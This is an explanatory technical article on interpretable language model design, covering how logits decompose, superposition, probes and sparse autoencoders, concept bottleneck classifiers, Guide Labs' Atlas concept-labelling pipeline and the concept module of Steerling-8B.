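# Interpretable language model architectures: concept attribution, visible reasoning and the detection of change after updates

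## How a language model produces a token and where an explanation can attach

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numerical parameters that determine the model's output, and looking at those numbers gives little idea of why the model produced a particular word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Most of this work tries to explain models that have already been trained. A smaller body of work changes the model's design, for example so that each prediction comes with a breakdown into named ideas, or so that the network is sparse enough to trace by hand. In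 either case, the explanation has to attach to some part of the computation, and much of what a person can learn from it depends on which part that is.

### One prediction, step by step

Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of the country shaped like a boot is", a good model should give most of the probability to "Rome".

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network design from 2017. It operates on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, traces how the model works. For each token, the largest GPT-2 looks up a list of 1,600 numbers called the token's embedding. Then 48 layers in turn revise the list at every position. The list is called the hidden state, and *h* stands for its final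 version.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, which is how the hidden state at "is" can come to depend on "capital", eight words earlier. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that both parts only ever add to what is already there. With *e* for the embedding, *a* for the attention outputs and *m* for the MLP outputs:

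h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₄₈ + m₄₈

They call this running total the residual stream. (The term has nothing to do with the residual of a concept-based model, which is the part of *h* that no concept accounts for.)

To get from *h* to a word, the model uses an output matrix *W*, which has one row of 1,600 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying *h* by the row for a token *y*, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives that token's score, its logit:

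logit(y) = h · W(y)

The softmax function then turns the 50,257 logits into probabilities by raising *e* (here the constant, about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to *W*. Such a model can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". For the boot sentence, it would have to predict the next token from "is" alone.

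A toy version makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the hidden state had two numbers instead of 1,600, that the first measured how strongly the text points to Italy and the second how strongly it calls for a capital city, and that *h* = (2, 1). With three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Row of *W* | From "Italy" | From "capital city" | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | (1.5, 2) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 84% |
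| Milan | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 11% |
| Paris | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4% |

The logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from each part of *h*, because multiplication by *W* is linear. Probabilities do not split this way. They depend only on the differences between logits, so the part that contributes most to a token's logit need not be the part that makes that token more probable than another. For example, "Italy" contributes more to Rome's logit than "capital city" does, but it adds the same 3 points to Milan's, and Rome's whole lead over Milan comes from "capital city".

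The same method works for any way of writing *h* as a sum. GPT-2 itself computes *h* as a sum of 97 terms, and their contributions add up to the logit of "Rome", apart from the effect of layer normalisation, a rescaling step before the output. An exact breakdown therefore takes little compute. But an explanation needs a breakdown into parts that a person can name, and a reader can't tell from "the MLP in layer 31 contributed 0.4" whether that contribution had anything to do with Italy.

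GPT-2 and most models since then are autoregressive. The program picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. A masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills several of them per pass, using the context on both sides. In the example in *dQwen3.5* (2026), a model with eight blanks fills two at each step and finishes in four steps. To train such a model, developers blank out a random share of the tokens in real text and adjust the model to give the original tokens a higher probability. The basic method never changes a token once it has been filled in because, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains, training doesn't teach the model to revise. Many of these models work through a text in blocks. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a conversion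 of the autoregressive model Gemma 4 that refines 256 tokens at a time and produces roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports 1,068 tokens per second for the company's commercial model Mercury 3. Both families end with the same step, in which the model multiplies a hidden state by *W* to get logits, and a diffusion model does this at each blank.

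### Why the numbers are hard to read

Unlike the numbers in the toy hidden state, those in a real one have no labels. Labelling each unit by watching when it becomes active is difficult because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron (one of the numbers inside an MLP) in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The individual entries of the residual stream are even harder to label because nothing in a transformer singles them out. An engineer could rotate the whole vector, together with every matrix that acts on it, without changing the outputs.

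For this reason, researchers mostly look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the entries. In older word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", which suggests one direction for gender and another for royalty. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

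A second difficulty is that there may be more such directions than the space has dimensions. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The hypothesis that networks use this to store more features than they have dimensions is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained one network to compress five artificial features, of unequal importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were usually active together, but it stored all five when each was rarely active.

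Superposition makes features interfere with each other. If a network represents five features as directions spaced evenly around a plane, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each of its neighbours. When features rarely coincide, the network can remove these false readings by subtracting a small constant and setting anything negative to zero, but the errors add up when features coincide often. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, as topics are in text, because most topics are absent from most sentences.

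It is less certain that large language models use superposition than the frequency of the term in the literature suggests. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, and Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without it. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and four features, exactly one of which is present at a time, and each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model has to guess among three tokens whenever the neuron is off, and the average loss is about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training on prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, though nothing is in superposition. Recent evidence also suggests that the neurons inside MLPs are more readable as they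 stand than this account implies.

### Three tools for reading a finished model

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to detect some property of the text. To build a probe for "Italy", a researcher would collect hidden states from sentences that are and are not about Italy, then fit a direction that separates the two groups. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it.

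A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each vector of activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and too much feature activation at once. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons. The run they studied most closely produced 4,096 features, many of them far easier to describe than the neurons.

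The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, applies *W* to the hidden state at an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. Early layers often produce nonsense, while middle layers produce plausible guesses. For example, after "model with 175", in a passage where the next word is "billion", GPT-2's intermediate layers favour "million". The method fails in some models because their intermediate states are not yet in a form that *W* can decode. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, for instance, it produces nothing interpretable before layer 21. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) fixes this with a learned correction for each layer. The newer Jacobian lens, described in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), measures how small changes to an intermediate state alter the model's later output.

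### Explaining a model afterwards, or building it to be explained

All of these tools are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied from outside to a model that was not trained to explain itself. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines a method as intrinsic, or built in, if its interpretable parts lie on the path by which the model computes its output, so that changing them changes the output. The position on the path matters most, because outside tools can also change the output. A researcher can add a probe's direction to an ordinary model's hidden state and shift what it writes, even though the model runs without the probe. A concept bottleneck meets the test because the prediction has to pass through its layer of named variables. The paper also counts hybrids as intrinsic, although they give up part of the guarantee for better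 performance by letting some information bypass the named variables.

The idea is older than language models. A generalised additive model, from the 1980s, predicts with a sum of one-variable curves:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

When a model adds up a separate curve for each input, anyone can plot the curves and see what each input contributes. This doesn't work for language, because what "boot" contributes depends on whether "country shaped like" comes before it. Newer designs keep some of the transparency but let the inputs interact. Gao and colleagues sort them into five families: functions simple enough to inspect, variables aligned with human concepts, representations that split into separate parts, explicit modules, and sparsity. Barez and colleagues make a coarser distinction that is more useful for many purposes. They separate concept bottlenecks, which impose meanings that people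 chose in advance, from sparse or modular designs, which impose only a structure and leave people to work out what the parts mean. For safety work they lean towards structure, because the dangerous behaviour may be one that nobody thought to include among the chosen concepts.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs on its own interpretable model, makes the most forceful case for building explanations into a model. Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it never creates the readable units that post-hoc tools look for. This claim is too strong, because Bricken and colleagues found thousands of readable features in a model trained only to predict. The weaker claim that ordinary training does not guarantee such units or tie them to the output seems right, and it is enough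 to motivate the research. Madsen and colleagues promise only reliable answers to certain specified questions, not a model in which people understand every neuron.

### Four questions about one answer

Suppose the model completes the boot sentence with "Rome" and someone asks why. Madsen and colleagues distinguish three things that person might mean.

One kind of explanation identifies which part of the input mattered. To test a word's effect, researchers can remove it, run the model again and measure how far the logit of "Rome" falls. If removing "boot" lowers the logit from 5 to 2, the word scores 3. An ordinary autoregressive model has no established way to represent a missing word, whereas a masked diffusion model is trained throughout on text with masked words.

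Or the person might want to know which idea mattered. Here the explanation attaches to *h*, just before *W*, and takes the form of the split in the table, with a term for whatever the concepts leave over:

logit(Rome) = share of "Italy" + share of "capital city" + … + residual

The request might also be for training data that resembles the output. Madsen and colleagues search for the training passages whose internal representations are closest to that of the output. For "Rome", these could be geography quizzes or a page about the shape of Italy. Madsen and colleagues state that this measures similarity, not influence. The model might have given the same answer if any one of those passages had been missing.

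The fourth question is what steps the model took to reach its answer. It might go from "boot" to Italy and then to Italy's capital, or it might skip Italy because it has seen the riddle often enough to memorize the answer. Removing words can't distinguish these two routes, since both need "boot" and "capital". The evidence has to come from the intermediate stages: the hidden states at successive layers, where a lens might show "Italy" before "Rome"; the order in which a diffusion model fills its blanks; or the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, provided that those steps produced the answer.

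## What counts as a concept and where concept labels come from

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable inside the model paired with a description for people. For example, the statement that "Italy" contributed 3 points to the logit of "Rome" joins a number inside the model to an English word. The variable, such as an activation or a direction in the hidden state, helps produce the output, and an engineer can change it. The description consists of a short label, a one-sentence explanation and a set of characteristic words. Concepts can be as broad as sport or as narrow as ranked-choice ballot counting, and they can capture style, such as sarcasm, as well as topic. Someone who knows the subject must be able to read a passage and judge whether the concept is present.

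A concept's label may not match the information its variable carries. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender, a problem researchers call concept leakage. As an invented example, suppose a model has to continue "The goalkeeper was injured, so the coach replaced", and the "sports" variable adds 1.2 to the logit of "him" and 0.2 to the logit of "her". These numbers could be accurate, so that switching the variable off would lower the two logits by exactly those amounts. A reader would still conclude that the topic of sport favoured "him", when the difference came from an association with gender that the label doesn't mention.

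Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect some mismatch between human concepts and a model's concepts in almost every case. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked sentiment reasonably well on a standard test, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, because people could easily assume from the familiar word that the unit works the way human judgements of sentiment do, and it probably differs from them in systematic ways.

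### Four places to get labels

A developer can start with the descriptions, as in a concept bottleneck, or with the variables, as with a sparse autoencoder.

Domain experts chose the concepts in the original concept bottleneck models, from 2020, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders. Experts know what matters in their field, but their time is expensive, and someone also has to label each training example with the concepts it contains. Ready-made lists cost less. Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023), in *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, sketched a way to train a language model with a closed set of concepts, perhaps Wikipedia categories. They also noted that any static dictionary is limited because concepts depend on context. "Snow" and "blizzard" are interchangeable as reasons for not getting home for the holidays, but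 "blizzard" can't replace "snow" in "snow cone".

A language model can write the list of concepts instead. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) queried ChatGPT once per class to get concepts for their text classifiers. They obtained 208 concepts for a sentiment dataset and 476 for DBpedia, which has 14 classes. Asking a language model whether each DBpedia concept appears in each of 560,000 training texts would have taken about 267 million queries. They instead used a sentence-embedding model, which turns text into vectors, and scored each concept by how closely its vector matched the text's vector, which took about 1.6 hours.

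The scores contained errors, so Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had written that concept for a class other than the text's. Accuracy rose by about 3.5 percentage points on average. But the correction also makes every concept label depend on the text's class. If "great acting" is on the list for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the acting gets a zero for it. The labelling therefore trains the variable to represent something closer to "great acting in a film the reviewer liked" than to its description.

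Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts, so nobody has to guess in advance which ones matter, but a feature they find may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Peng and colleagues describe the usual way of naming features. A language model compares texts on which a feature is strongly active with texts on which it is not, and proposes what the first group has in common. A second step checks whether that description predicts the feature's activity.

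Guide Labs took labels from the training text. Madsen and colleagues wanted a library that covered everything in a modern training corpus, but existing libraries were too narrow, restricted to single words, or not guaranteed to be meaningful to people.

### How Atlas turns documents into labels

Guide Labs built its labelling system, Atlas, to supply concepts for Steerling-8B, its interpretable model with 8 billion parameters. Atlas starts from a sample of 6.6 million documents, balanced between web pages, academic and encyclopedic writing, mathematics, code, and question-and-answer text. A program splits the documents into 44 million chunks of consecutive sentences, each about 150 tokens long, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, then writes 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, describing features such as topic, purpose and tone. Guide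 Labs chose this model largely because its output kept to the required format, as a failure rate of 1% would have ruined nearly half a million chunks.

This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct, and many of those meant nearly the same thing. To group similar tags, an embedding model turned each one into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up together. Mistral scored each cluster for coherence, using tags from its centre, from its edge and at random. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) reports that 17,443 clusters failed this check, leaving 62,557. Mistral then used 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster to write a label of up to six words and a one-sentence description. Several rounds of merging near-duplicates reduced these to about 33,600 concepts.

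The developers added 126 labels from lists they had drawn up separately: roughly 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment. This brought the total to 33,732.

Monson and colleagues show what happens to a passage about the Mesopotamian goddess Inanna, who has two suitors, the farmer Enkimdu and the god Dumuzi:

| Tag | Concept label |
|---|---|
| mythology | Mythological narratives |
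| mesopotamian-mythology | Ancient Mesopotamian studies |
| god-relationships | Divine being classifications |
| goddess-suitors | Divine Feminine Figures |
| character-conflicts | Interpersonal disputes |

The labels lose some detail. "Goddess-suitors" summarizes the passage about as well as two words can, but the corresponding label omits the suitors.

The full training corpus has about 11 billion chunks, 250 times as many as the sample. The developers trained a small annotator on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks and used it, instead of Mistral, to label the whole corpus of about 1.5 trillion tokens. The annotator gives each chunk a list of labels but doesn't indicate which words they are based on.

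The concepts in a library depend on the corpus used to build it. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes an improved version of the pipeline that produced 16,790 concepts from a collection of educational web pages. Science accounts for 38% of these concepts, partly because of how the developers balanced the sample. Some of the labels apply too widely to explain much. For example, "matter-of-fact" is on 84% of the chunks.

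### What a missing label means

Mistral tagged the concepts it detected in a chunk but didn't list the ones that were absent. The labels are therefore positive-only. A label means that the concept is present, but the lack of one could mean either that the concept is absent or that Mistral failed to detect it. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes unlabeled concepts as "unknown" rather than "negative". In the Inanna example, none of the five labels mentions farming, although one of the suitors is a farmer.

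An ordinary yes-or-no classifier would treat the missing label as a no, and training would penalise it for detecting farming in the passage. Madsen and colleagues apply the ordinary loss only where the annotator has a label to learn from. On its own, this would reward an annotator for answering yes to everything, so they add a second loss that discourages overconfident predictions for the unlabelled concepts. Steerling-8B itself has no such protection against missing labels. In the formula Madsen and colleagues give for its concept loss, each label is either 1 or 0, and the loss penalises the model for activating a concept labelled 0.

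Missing labels also distort the usual accuracy measures, because a correct prediction counts as an error if the original tags left it out. The developers relied instead on ratings, mostly from Mistral, of how strongly each label applies to its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts 3.50, and the annotator's predictions on new text 2.94, just under the score for "moderately present". Madsen and colleagues count a 2 as a success, which is generous because the judge's instructions define a 2 as a minimal or surface-level connection.

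Another weakness is that Mistral both wrote the tags and judged them. Human raters scored small samples of tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, so Mistral's scores there do not seem too high. But the raters did not score the annotator's predictions, which are the labels Steerling-8B learned from.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can give a fluent name to a cluster that makes no sense, and another model may well accept the name. Madsen and colleagues therefore ran a two-phase study with people.

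For the first, they sampled 100 concepts from across the library and listed the words that are unusually common in each concept's chunks. They ranked words by lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "goddess" occurred in 5% of a concept's chunks and in 0.01% of all chunks, its lift would be 500. Nine annotators, who saw the word lists without the labels, named each list and rated how clearly its words formed a single concept. The 303 responses averaged 3.52 out of 5. Annotators rated the list as a recognisable concept (a 4 or 5) in 55% of responses, as borderline in 27%, and as incoherent or noisy in 17%.

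In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas labels averaged 3.98, and names that other annotators had written in the first phase averaged 3.50. Labels taken from other concepts averaged 2.72 when they had a similar embedding and 2.08 when they came from a nearby place in the library's subject classification. These lower ratings show that the annotators weren't simply approving any plausible label.

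For these concepts, the Atlas labels are at least as good as names people wrote from the same word lists. This doesn't mean that Mistral is better at naming, because it had seen dozens of tags for each concept and the people had only the words. The first phase is less encouraging than the second, since annotators found no clearly recognisable concept in more than two-fifths of responses. Word lists give little evidence and some of the topics are technical, so a better-informed annotator might have recognised more of them.

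Neither phase involved Steerling-8B; the words came from labelled text. The results support the claim that "sports" is a sensible name for a certain group of texts, but they don't show whether the variable that training ties to that label represents sport, sport plus gender, or something else.

To test that, people have to look at the variable. Sun and colleagues did this for their classifier by showing raters a variable's label beside the texts on which it was most active and asking how well the two matched. Madsen and colleagues use a more automated test for Steerling-8B. They take the tokens whose logits a concept's direction raises most and have Mistral rate from 1 to 5 how well those tokens match the label, with an average rating of 3.77. This test does examine the model, but it could easily miss the problem with "sports". The top tokens might be words like "football", "league" and "coach",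 with "him" also raised but by too little to appear among them.

### The case for designing concepts

*From Found to Designed* (Shani, July 2026) argues that researchers should stop treating concepts mainly as things to discover in finished models. Human concepts stay fairly stable across encounters and between people, and people combine them to understand new situations. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a model's features will have either property. Shani's main evidence is that only a fraction of a sparse autoencoder's features recur when researchers retrain it from a different random start.

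Shani therefore wants developers to treat concepts as a design decision as important as tokenization or attention. They would choose whether concepts come from the model's own representations or from an outside source such as a knowledge graph, and where concepts enter: the training objective, the architecture, text generation or a later analysis. The paper classifies existing work by these choices and does not test a model of its own.

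The evidence on random starts is weaker than it looks because it comes from retraining the autoencoder, the tool used to measure the language model's representations. Different results from the same language model show that the autoencoder is unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about whether the model's own representations are. Shani also cites a finding that the features that recur tend to be the functionally important ones.

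With a fixed concept library, every training run of a model like Steerling-8B can use the same 33,732 labels, which would make two versions easier to compare. The variables behind those labels may still behave differently in each version, and Shani notes that researchers have so far run stability tests only on post-hoc methods. Shani also acknowledges drawbacks to choosing concepts in advance. Someone has to decide whose concepts to use, and a model that has to fit them too early may lose distinctions it would otherwise have learned.

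### Ideas that nobody put on the list

A predefined list of concepts leaves out any that its makers did not anticipate. Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a person supplies the concept from tasks in which the concept is the answer. On 113 classification tasks of the first kind, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the hidden states directly. But a question like "what makes people click on a headline?" doesn't supply a concept, so a method that proposes candidates is valuable. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher didn't know was relevant.

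A large library is also useful when a reader doesn't know in advance which concepts drove an output, because the reader can sort all 33,732 by contribution. It is much less useful when the relevant concept is missing, which is what worries Barez and colleagues about dangerous behaviour. Nearly all the Atlas labels describe the content of texts, and only 8 concern alignment.

Hewitt and colleagues raise the harder possibility that no word exists for a concept. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol, and Hewitt and colleagues say people still don't understand the general idea behind it. Such ideas can be learnable, since other researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words may always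 be possible, but think it would be too cumbersome for regular use. Such descriptions wouldn't help Atlas anyway, because it builds its labels from tags on existing text, and an idea that no text expresses would never receive a tag.

Guide Labs responds by adding variables without labels. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes about 100,000 of these unknown concepts, which the model learns alongside the known ones. To name one, the developers look at the tokens it promotes most. They found concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. On a measure of coherence computed from the model's representations, most unknown concepts score between 0.20 and 0.30, against 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones. However, a language model rated both groups about equally clear.

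These variables make the list less restrictive, but they have the same problems as found features. Someone has to name them after training, and no fixed description links a variable in one training run to a variable in the next. Naming them by their top tokens also works better for ideas that show up in particular words or spellings than for a concept such as an unusual strategy in an argument, which might have no typical tokens.

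In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to make the concepts a text classifier discovers understandable while it trains. The classifier learns 20 concepts without concept labels. GPT-4o describes each concept, a second model uses the description to predict which words should activate it, and the prediction error is added to the training loss. The classifier is as accurate as ordinary ones. However, when GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, further training pushes that concept's activity towards zero, which would also suppress a useful concept that people have no words for yet.

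## Sending predictions through named concepts

A model with a concept bottleneck first predicts a set of named concepts and then derives its answer from them. Researchers built such models to recognise faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea and showed that a modern network can have a bottleneck and still be accurate.

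One of their models grades the severity of arthritis in a knee x-ray:

x-ray → ten clinical features → grade

A large network estimates the ten features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a small network turns those estimates into a grade from 0 to 3. Radiologists provided the labels for the features. A developer can build this from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that penalises the difference between each unit's output and its concept's label.

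The grade depends on the x-ray only through those ten numbers, so a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can overwrite one number and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, replacing two of the ten estimates with the radiologists' values cut the model's typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. An edit like this shows how the model responds to a different estimate, but not how removing a bone spur would affect the patient's knee.

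The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task. Without any corrections, the best bottleneck models had an error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. It reduced accuracy slightly on a second task, in which bottleneck models identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The best of them got 19.9% of the photographs wrong, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. But the bottleneck model did better when researchers trained both kinds of model on pictures that always showed a species against the same kind of background and then switched the backgrounds. Its error was 48%, against 63% for the ordinary network, probably because many species share an attribute like black wings, so the attribute isn't tied to any one background.

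Developers can train the second half on the true concept labels, independently of the first half, or train both halves jointly, so that errors in the final answer also change the concept units. Joint training gave the most accurate bird model, with an error of 19.9% against 24.0% for independent training, but independently trained models responded better to corrections. In one joint x-ray model with a very low weight on the concept loss, entering the true concept values made the grades slightly worse, because the units no longer matched their labels. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, questioned joint training more broadly after using post-hoc tools to trace concepts back to the input and finding that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

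### Bottlenecks for text classification

The first text versions relied on labels from GPT-4 or humans, which limited them to small datasets. Sun and colleagues scaled the design to datasets with more than 500,000 texts by using their automatic concept scores as labels.

In their classifier, a pretrained language model turns the text into a vector, and a concept layer turns the vector into one number per concept, called its activation. Training pulls these activations towards the text's concept scores. The classifier then sets negative activations to zero, because a negative value for "great acting" could mean either that the review doesn't discuss the acting or that the acting is bad. A final linear layer scores each class by adding up the concepts' contributions, each of which is the concept's activation times its weight for that class. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so a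 reader has fewer concepts to check.

With RoBERTa-base as the pretrained model, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck | Bottleneck without label correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 97.8% | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| AG News (4 topics) | 95.1% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| DBpedia (14 classes) | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

The bottleneck matches the ordinary classifier only with the label correction, which ties each concept label to the text's class. The last column may therefore better indicate how well the concepts predict the class on their own.

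A classifier with hundreds of concepts is also hard to read. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the task, without needing a predefined list. A 9-billion-parameter language model identifies the topics of each text, and a clustering algorithm groups them into candidate concepts. The method ranks each candidate by how much it matters to an existing classifier's predictions and how reliably a direction in that classifier's hidden state detects it.

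The method then starts with enough concepts to cover 99% of the training texts and trains two versions of the bottleneck. One uses only the concepts, while the other adds a residual, a path that carries any information the concepts leave out. If the version without the residual performs at least 95% as well as the other, the method treats the concepts as complete and deletes the residual. Otherwise it adds more concepts and repeats the comparison.

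On AG News, this procedure stopped at 12 concepts, while the method of Sun and colleagues used 41. Accuracy was 90.6%, against 91.0% for the unconstrained classifier. The concept variables also matched their labels better, with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed concepts and false alarms, and has a maximum of 100) of 74.5 against 56.0. On medical abstracts, accuracy fell further, from 62.7% to 56.7%. The stopping rule doesn't prevent this because it compares the bottleneck with its own residual version, not with the original classifier.

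Bhan and colleagues obtained these figures using concepts from a rival labelling method, which takes one query per text and concept. With concepts from their own cheaper pipeline, the F1 score for concept detection on AG News fell to 52.1, although classification accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Evidently, a classifier can predict the right class even when it detects the concepts poorly.

One of their examples also shows how little a small set of concepts can convey. Changing the word "stock" to "man" in a news item flipped the prediction from business to sport, and the concept layer shifted from "Financial terms related to money" to "Acronyms/initials". Bhan and colleagues reasonably present this as a way to expose a misunderstanding in the model, but a reader who saw only the concept label could not tell why the item was classified as sport.

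None of these classifiers shows which words activated a concept. CLARITY, the model that Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, adds that step:

text → selected words → concepts → label

The first part of the model gives each token a 1 if it is selected and a 0 if not. One loss limits how much text the model can select, and another adds up the differences between neighbouring tokens' values. This total is 2 for the selection 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 5 for 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, so training favours unbroken phrases. The concept layer works from the selected words. To test whether a concept matters, a researcher can set its activation to 0 or 1 and measure how much the label's probability changes.

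Bailleux and colleagues report competitive accuracy on five datasets. The model did particularly well on DBpedia, perhaps because well-defined topics are easier to express as concepts than sentiment is. The design's weakness is its training objective, which rewards correct labels, unbroken selections, distinct concepts and sparse activations. No term compares a concept variable with a human description, so nothing in training gives the variable a meaning that a person would recognise.

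In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) insert a fixed layer into an existing model. The layer measures how similar the hidden state is to each of 100 concepts from Wikipedia's category system, then rebuilds the hidden state from those 100 similarities. A short round of training adapts the later layers to the loss of information. They tested this on a small sentence-embedding model with hidden states of 384 numbers. Accuracy on three classification tasks stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original, and the predictions matched the original model's for 93% to 99% of texts. These results are good, but they are little evidence that the particular concepts matter. A hundred numbers can hold a lot of information, and many other sets of 100 directions might have been enough to sort news into four topics.

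### Why generation needs unlabelled concepts

An AG News classifier assigns each text one of four labels, whereas Steerling-8B predicts one of 100,281 tokens at every position. Most of those token predictions have little to do with the text's topic.

If a bottleneck contained only labelled concepts, "law" and every other concept could be as active after "The" as after "The judge" in a news story about a trial. The output matrix *W* would then receive the same vector in both places and give the same probabilities, though a noun should follow "The" and a verb should follow "The judge". The model also needs to track names, spelling, word endings and whether a bracket is open, which few people would include in a list of concepts.

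If a model had only labelled variables, training would in practice make them carry grammar as well as topics, a problem known as concept leakage. Activations are continuous numbers, so small variations in "law" or "sports" could come to encode whether a noun or a verb comes next, which would improve the model's writing. Unlabelled variables can carry this information instead.

Sun and colleagues also combined labelled units with unsupervised ones when they extended their method from classification to generation. They used this version to build a chatbot that detects toxic queries and lets users control its responses. Madsen and colleagues trace the design to concept bottleneck generative models, from 2024, which route information through both known and unknown concepts and use an extra loss to keep the two separate.

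The extra loss is meant to address a problem that Koh and colleagues had already pointed out. Information that bypasses the labelled concepts on its way to the answer may include the same ideas. A user could then set "law" to zero and still get legal text, because an unlabelled variable also represents law.

### The concept module in Steerling-8B

The concept module sits between Steerling-8B's transformer and the output matrix *W*.

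Two small networks read the hidden state *h*. The known head computes an activation *k* for each of the 33,732 labelled concepts from Atlas, and the unknown head computes an activation *u* for each unlabelled concept. Both use the sigmoid function, which turns any number *z* into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A sigmoid turns a raw score of 2.2 for "law" into an activation of 0.9, and a score of −1.4 for "sports" into 0.2. Because each activation is calculated separately, "law" and "sports" can both be close to 1 in a story about a footballer's trial. Softmax would prevent this, since its activations must sum to 1.

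Each concept also has an embedding, a vector of the same length as *h* that the model learns in training, much as it learns one for each token. The embedding of known concept *i* is K(i) and that of unknown concept *j* is U(j). The module multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds up the results:

known part = k₁K(1) + k₂K(2) + …

unknown part = u₁U(1) + u₂U(2) + …

residual = h − known part − unknown part

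*W* then acts on the sum of the three parts, so the logit of a token *y* splits in the same way:

logit(y) = Σ kᵢ (K(i) · W(y)) + Σ uⱼ (U(j) · W(y)) + residual · W(y)

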